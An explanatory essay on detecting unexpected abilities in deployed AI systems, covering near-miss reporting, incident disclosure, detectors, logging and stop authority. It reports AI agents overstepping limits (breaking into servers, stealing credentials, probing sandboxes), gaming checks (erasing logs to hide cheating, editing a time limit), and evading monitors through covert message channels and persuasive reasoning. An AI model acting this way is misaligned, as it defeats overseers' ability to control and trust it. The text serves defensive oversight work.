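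A seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in, and reported it. The ship sent all its airborne planes to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation. The commander accepted a large and certain disruption to deal with a small risk, and then showed that he wanted such reports. At OpenAI on 27 June 2026, by contrast, the staff who had found the message board let the test continue.

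These habits could strengthen all four steps from a signal to a response, but the evidence for them comes largely from organisations that researchers chose because they had succeeded. Others with the same habits may have failed, but researchers did not look for them. Studying only successes can mislead in the same way as studying only failures. The political scientist Scott Sagan showed the danger in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. The record looked excellent from outside because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but Sagan found many close calls and people who had played them down.

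Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe ran a better test in 2007 with 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units. Units whose nurses reported more of these habits recorded fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months. But well-staffed units might have both better habits and fewer falls. Recorded error counts also depend on how willing people are to report errors. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led hospital teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to mention them.

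### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. NASA's analysts read each report, remove anything that identifies the sender, and warn airlines and the regulator about hazards. A pilot who reports within ten days generally escapes a penalty for breaking a rule by mistake,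 but this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

Pilots clearly use the system, since NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year. It has brought many hazards to light, but nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and radar improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

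AI has nothing on this scale. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industry as models for collecting data on accidents and near misses, but defines an AI incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm. Under a strict reading of that definition, the first notes on OpenAI's message board could have been left out. The testing organisation METR keeps a wider collection, which draws on developers' public documents, private reports from companies, and cheating in METR's own tests, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). By May the collection had 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

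### Publishing before anyone can explain

In September 2026 OpenAI took a similar step when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of odd behaviour. The company commits to publishing such reports whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated the behavior" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*). This policy suits reports of unexpected abilities, because staff who must explain an oddity before reporting it will be tempted to wait or to settle for the first familiar explanation.

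Under the procedure Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff review it. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer. An employee whom colleagues overrule can appeal to senior leadership.

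If the team that saw the message board on 26 May had flagged it that day under these rules, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by 11 June, even if the case had needed a minor investigation. That deadline was more than two weeks before the on-call staff let the hacking test continue. But somebody would have had to think the board was worth flagging, and the case might have been put on the slowest track because the agents had used a flaw in another company's software.

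The six reports also hint at a delay in detection. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour within the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident, an upload of data to a public website, to October 2025. If both are right, more than four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed it.

The best evidence for early disclosure predates the framework. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins within three days. A published report can help other operators notice what they have already recorded, but it may also mislead them if it includes a hasty explanation, as Anthropic's July report did.

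Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but said it "remains internal and voluntary" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026)). OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment and when a case is ready. American pilots report to NASA because it can't punish them, whereas OpenAI's staff report to colleagues and, on appeal, to the executives who decide whether a test continues. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say that staff have become afraid to speak up, which would be a serious problem for a system that depends on volunteers.

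### Asking outsiders why it happened

In a post of 28 July, METR proposed that companies go beyond disclosure by logging incidents systematically and having independent researchers lead, or at least review, deeper investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators should establish what the models did and under which safeguards, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned remedies would remove those causes.

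Investigating an unexpected behaviour requires extensive access. METR asks to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, researchers would also train models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though METR suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

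The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can compel companies to hand over evidence. The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this. The investigators agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), and they could not run the research prototype. They took no payment, which removes one reason to be lenient, but they depended on OpenAI for everything they saw.

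Experiments can correct a first interpretation of a model's behaviour, whether that interpretation was too suspicious or too charitable. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not prove a harmful motive, and that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. In Anthropic's case, however, replaying the runs undermined its fairly innocent first explanation. Anthropic did this work itself, so the case is evidence for thorough investigation more than for independent investigation.

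In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), METR's president, said that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing. There is a case for getting these facts from someone independent, because a company that could face lawsuits and new laws over an incident may have an incentive to play it down.

### Which practices have the best evidence

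The table ranks the practices by how well anyone has tested them, not by how well they work.

| Practice | Best evidence | Result | Step it is meant to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Randomised trial with working analysts, and a second experiment | No clear gain in accuracy | Interpretation |
| Sincere dissent instead of a devil's advocate | Laboratory experiments | More and better solutions | Interpretation |
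| Premortem | Laboratory experiment | Less confidence in a plan | Noticing |
| Open-ended testing | One blind test with four teams | Three found the planted objective | Recording, by producing a signal |
| High-reliability habits | Correlations in hospitals, studies of successes | Fewer recorded errors | All four |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Five decades of use without a comparison group | Many hazards found, effect on crashes unknown | Recording and response |
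| Publishing unexplained incidents | One case that prompted a search elsewhere | Three break-ins found | Noticing, by other operators |
| Independent root-cause investigation | A few inquiries | Better account of what agents did | Interpretation |
| The 9/11 Commission's four steps | None | Unknown | Noticing and response |

The most rigorously tested practice has shown no clear benefit, and some of the more promising ones have barely been tested. Open-ended testing has the evidence most relevant to AI operators, because the teams were looking for something unknown in an actual model. Near-miss reporting has the longest record of finding hazards in ordinary work. A small firm can use a simple version of both by giving someone an afternoon to explore what the assistant can do and by thanking employees who report odd logins.

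The right-hand column is more optimistic than the rest of the table, especially about response. A pilot's report leads to a warning that an airline can ignore, and OpenAI's deadlines are for publishing a report, not for stopping a run. Most of the practices also assume that a record exists. If the letting firm keeps deleting the assistant's scripts, an outside investigator won't be able to read them.

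## How to monitor a deployed AI system for new abilities

A firm that starts keeping its assistant's scripts must also decide who reads them, what to look for, and what to do about a script nobody can explain. These decisions have a natural order, which starts with listing what the system should be able to do and ends with naming somebody who can switch it off. Reliability engineers make similar decisions about ordinary machines, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts their methods to AI. The incidents of 2026 suggest most of the remaining steps. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, though parts of it rest on simple arithmetic.

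### Write down what would be a surprise

The operator begins with a dated page that states what the system is for, which model, instructions and tools it uses, what it may access, and which observations would be unexpected. For the hypothetical letting firm, the page would state that the assistant reads mailboxes, converts attachments and writes notes. It would list as unexpected a login to any other system and a note containing figures from a system that nobody had connected to the assistant. With the second item on the list, even somebody who never looked at a script could have recognized that the note on overdue rents was unexpected.

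A firm can define surprises more easily by a language model's access than by its abilities, because the firm knows what it connected the model to but can't list everything the model might be able to do. Any access beyond those connections counts as a surprise. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted program.

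Operators should also write down time and spending limits. In 2024 Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a program that runs experiments by itself. When experiments ran past the time allowed, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* uses this example to show how an agent can reach a result by getting around a constraint. An operator who has written down the limit can set an alarm for changes to the code file that contains it.

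*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways somebody could misuse their systems, and that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature, especially for systems whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and connected software. Even a short, dated list is useful, because staff can later check whether an event contradicted what they expected or only seems to have done so in hindsight.

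### Record actions as well as answers

Pan and colleagues want a log that links each task and the exact configuration of the system to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the changes it made to its memory, and every effect it had outside the system. The letting firm needs a simpler log of every script, outside connection and password the assistant used. This log also needs to show which machine each login came from, because the accounts system recorded only the bookkeeper's name.

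The firm should also count its ordinary sessions, because it cannot calculate a rate from incident reports alone. Three odd logins in 300 sessions are much more worrying than three in 3 million.

Agents may interfere with the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated scorer. None of the attempts it observed changed the records that its scorers and monitors read, and it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But on 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A separate program should therefore write the log to storage that the agent has no credentials for, and staff should regularly trigger a harmless test event to check that it appears in the log.

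### What clean tests can rule out

Testing before release cannot replace records of ordinary use, because a small number of tests will probably miss a rare ability. If a system shows an ability on average once in 10,000 trials, 1,000 independent tests have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>). A tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At the same rate, the ability would appear about 1,000 times in 10 million sessions of ordinary use.

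An operator who has seen no sightings can use similar arithmetic to put an upper bound on the true rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no sightings in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> for small *p*. This equals 5 per cent when *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So *n* trials without a sighting give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n*, meaning that any higher rate would have produced at least one sighting more than 95 per cent of the time.

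| Trials without a sighting | Upper bound on the rate | Appearances per million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound is valid only if the trials resemble real use and reviewers would recognise the ability when it appeared. If they would recognise only half the cases, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. It also applies only to the configuration the testers used. If an ability depends on a tool they did not connect, it will not appear in their trials but may appear daily for a customer who has connected that tool.

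### Detectors and false alarms

A deployed system runs often enough for rare events to occur, but at that scale false alarms become the main difficulty. A detector is a program, often another language model, that checks sessions for a specified concern, such as the use of somebody else's password. If 10 million sessions include 10 real cases, a detector that catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions will raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst who opens one of these alerts at random has about one chance in 1,100 of finding a real case.

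A second review by a slower, more thorough program reduces the alerts to a manageable number. The table is based on the assumption that this review keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is true | Time for a person to read them, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | about 1,670 hours |
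| After a second review | about 8 | about 100 | 1 in 13 | about 18 hours |

The second review reduces one person's work from roughly a year to a few days, but misses one more case on average. These figures hold only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Anthropic's monitor overlooked nearly all of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning about a simulation. If a second reviewer accepted the same reasoning and kept only a tenth of the nine true alerts, fewer than one would reach a person on average. The second stage should therefore be given different evidence, such as network records without the model's explanation of them.

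The first stage can use broad criteria if another program reads most of what it flags. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts for break-ins, the first scan checked only for simple signs, such as public web addresses, and passed on about 2 per cent of the transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

An operator can estimate how often a detector catches a behaviour by planting harmless imitations of it. If the detector catches 45 out of 50, its true success rate for such cases probably lies between 78 and 97 per cent. The rate could be far lower for behaviour that nobody thought to imitate.

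A detector also misses activity that never reaches it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitors could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of what its stronger models (GPT-5.5 and above) did as agents inside the company. At that coverage, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour in monitored activity would catch between 68 and 85 per cent of all misbehaviour, or less if agents misbehave more often in unmonitored activity.

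### Grouping sessions to find what nobody specified

A detector can look for a concern only after somebody has described it. To find concerns nobody has described, an operator can group similar sessions and read a description of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built. Claude summarises and groups conversations so that staff can see patterns across millions of them without reading any. For example, elder care came up unusually often in Japanese conversations. Anthropic also uses the system to watch for what the paper calls "unknown unknowns" when it launches new capabilities.

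Clio is better at finding common surprises than rare ones. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* lists minimum group sizes as a privacy safeguard, and ten cases in 10 million sessions would probably be too few to form a group. The descriptions also tend to reflect what users ask for, so the session on overdue rents would join thousands of others under a heading such as "preparing notes for meetings". To find new abilities, an operator would do better to group sessions by what the system did: the programs it ran, the addresses it contacted and the credentials it used. A vendor with thousands of customers might then find a small group of sessions in which its email summariser logged in to accounting software.

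Both methods can miss an ability that is both rare and unspecified. Reading sessions at random would hardly help, since a person who read 1,000 of the 10 million would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one of the ten cases. Operators are more likely to discover such an ability when a side effect triggers a general alarm, as in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, or when a user mentions something odd.

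The system described in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 update to the paper. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each use it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and details that might help people break its usage rules. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare use before and after. This is a good design for spotting new abilities.

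However, the pilot had a large gap because Anthropic included no data from customers on its Team and Enterprise plans or from those who connect their own software to Claude. The second group builds scaffolds and supplies tools, so it is especially likely to bring out abilities that Anthropic's own tests did not show.

### Keep a place for the unexplained

Most alerts have an ordinary cause, so staff who must name a cause before closing an alert will usually name an ordinary one. The letting firm's IT administrator closed hers as a bug. A ticket category for unexplained events would let her record that she did not know the cause. Such tickets would have to stay open, even if a month passed or the odd logins stopped, until she reproduced the event or ran a check that would have given a different result if her explanation were wrong.

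Someone should also read the unexplained cases together, perhaps once a week. Events that look trivial on their own may have a single cause, as the five signs did on the night before the Hamas attack.

Without a limit on open cases, signals will get lost in this category too. If ten cases arrive each week and staff can settle eight, about a hundred will be waiting after a year. An operator could set a limit of, say, twenty, above which it must either add reviewers or withdraw some of the system's permissions. The limit gives managers a reason to pay for investigations, but also to discourage staff from using the category. A second person should therefore recheck a random sample of the alerts that others closed as harmless. The sample would also show how often staff dismiss alerts correctly, which can't be learned from histories of failure.

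### When to test again

Evidence about an AI system goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow, and to retest the parts that the change affects. A new group of users is also a change, because they will ask for different things. A firm that rents its assistant should have the vendor agree to announce changes to the underlying model, because the firm might not notice them otherwise.

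In its investigation, OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed its agents, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. Even raising a spending limit, which lets a system work for longer, may therefore lead to behaviour that earlier tests did not show.

Repeating every test after each small change would be too expensive for most operators. A firm could rerun about twenty standard tasks each time and save thorough testing for a new model or tool. At least one task should be impossible with the permitted tools, because OpenAI's agents first improvised when they could not get the files they needed. The firm should run that task in an isolated copy of its systems, with invented data and passwords that don't work on any real system.

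### Search the old records

When staff learn to recognise a new pattern, they should search existing records for it. OpenAI did this after July, searching the written reasoning from millions of past runs. It found other channels that agents had improvised during training, for example by putting messages into web addresses listed on a shared page. Its timeline now dates the first file that agents wrote to the package server to 20 April, three weeks before the first note asking for a file. The method that found the old cases can also be used to monitor new sessions.

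Operators can review past activity only if they still have the records. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so deleting transcripts after 90 days would have erased the evidence. But the letting firm's transcripts contain tenants' letters, bank details and passwords, so keeping them longer increases the amount a thief could take.

One compromise is to delete the full text after a few weeks and keep an outline for a year or more. The outline would list the time of each action, the program, the address it contacted and a coded reference to the password it used. Pan and colleagues accept that operators may protect sensitive content if enough remains to reconstruct an event. The firm's outline would show that the assistant had logged in to the accounts system, but not the old email where it had found the password.

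### Who can stop the system

On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board and advised that the test need not stop. Under the company's new rules, programs that read the models' reasoning and actions alert security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page somebody at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the test. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

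If both targets are met, an hour passes between detection and a pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but not every part of it. On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35. Three minutes later a Hugging Face server opened it and disclosed secrets, and by 05:04 the stolen credentials were on the message board. This took 29 minutes, one minute less than the target for the first notification.

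Some actions need a check before they take effect. Pan and colleagues propose sending every tool call, request for credentials and outside message through a separate program that the agent cannot disable. The response would grow with the danger, from extra logging to a pause, a request for human approval, a block, or isolation of the whole system. Too many approval requests would bring back the delays that lead companies to remove people from the process, so companies should reserve them for actions they cannot undo.

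Pausing by default also makes false alarms more disruptive. If a detector sends 100 false alerts a month to the people on call, and 20 of them take more than half an hour to clear, work will stop unnecessarily 20 times a month. Managers will then be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. A good second review helps keep the pausing rule in place, as well as saving the reviewers' time.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. The May message board would qualify. But the list is based on what went wrong last time, so staff should also be able to report unexplained cases to the same people.

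Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless unless somebody can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. They studied researchers who test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, and argue that supervisors need knowledge of the system, a view of its actions, real control over it, and enough time to intervene. Without these, a supervisor mainly takes the blame. At the letting firm, real control would mean allowing the IT administrator to switch off the assistant's scripts without asking the office manager, and giving her a deputy for when she is away.

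The firm should also name the person who may restart the system and set a condition for doing so. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after repairing the server, without an explanation of why the agents had taken it over. Its new rules will specify who approves a return to service.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models as "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring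 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because the models lack certain abilities, a new ability could raise it, and Anthropic would depend on its monitoring to find out. METR's doubts are therefore more serious than its agreement about the current risk might suggest.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and they changed no conclusions. Later reviews should have more evidence to draw on. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and the company has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

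### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and to report serious incidents, but these duties do not apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many AI agents will not be covered even then. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its supplier intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as the courts or access to education. An assistant that summarises a letting firm's email would probably meet none of these conditions. The law classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, much as operators do when they regard it as a tool, so an ability outside that purpose need not change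 its legal category.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect them. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains in detail how to comply, but signing it is voluntary. The duty to report serious incidents does not clearly require anyone to report a new ability that has done no harm.

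Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly. At the letting firm, the model's developer knows how it trained the model, the vendor knows which tools it added, and only the firm knows that an old email contained a password. All three could meet their obligations, and still none of them would have enough information to recognise the new ability.

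### Cost and open-weight models

Having a language model read every session is expensive, but a large operator can afford it. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If an average session is 5,000 tokens long, 10 million sessions contain 50 billion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, reading them all once would cost $50,000. If a simple filter passed only 2 per cent of them to the model, that would fall to $1,000, plus the cost of the filter and the people who read the final alerts.

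If the assistant needs to contact only the mail server, a small firm can use a cheaper method, a rule that blocks and reports any other connection. This requires no language model and should produce few false alarms. It would have stopped the login to the accounts system. It would not show what the assistant could do with its permitted connections, so somebody would still have to read a few scripts.

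Most of this monitoring is harder for the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download and run. The developer receives no records of the model's use, cannot alert anyone on call, and cannot withdraw copies that people already have. Users can also train the model further or remove its safeguards. The developer therefore has to rely much more on what users choose to publish and on tests before release, which should include further training and capable scaffolds.

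The firm that runs an open-weight model is in a better position because it can keep complete records without sending tenants' letters to an outside company. The weights also stay the same until the firm replaces them, so it always knows when a new version needs testing. But it has to do all the monitoring itself, and with only a few thousand sessions a year, it may never see an ability that the model's other users encounter every day.
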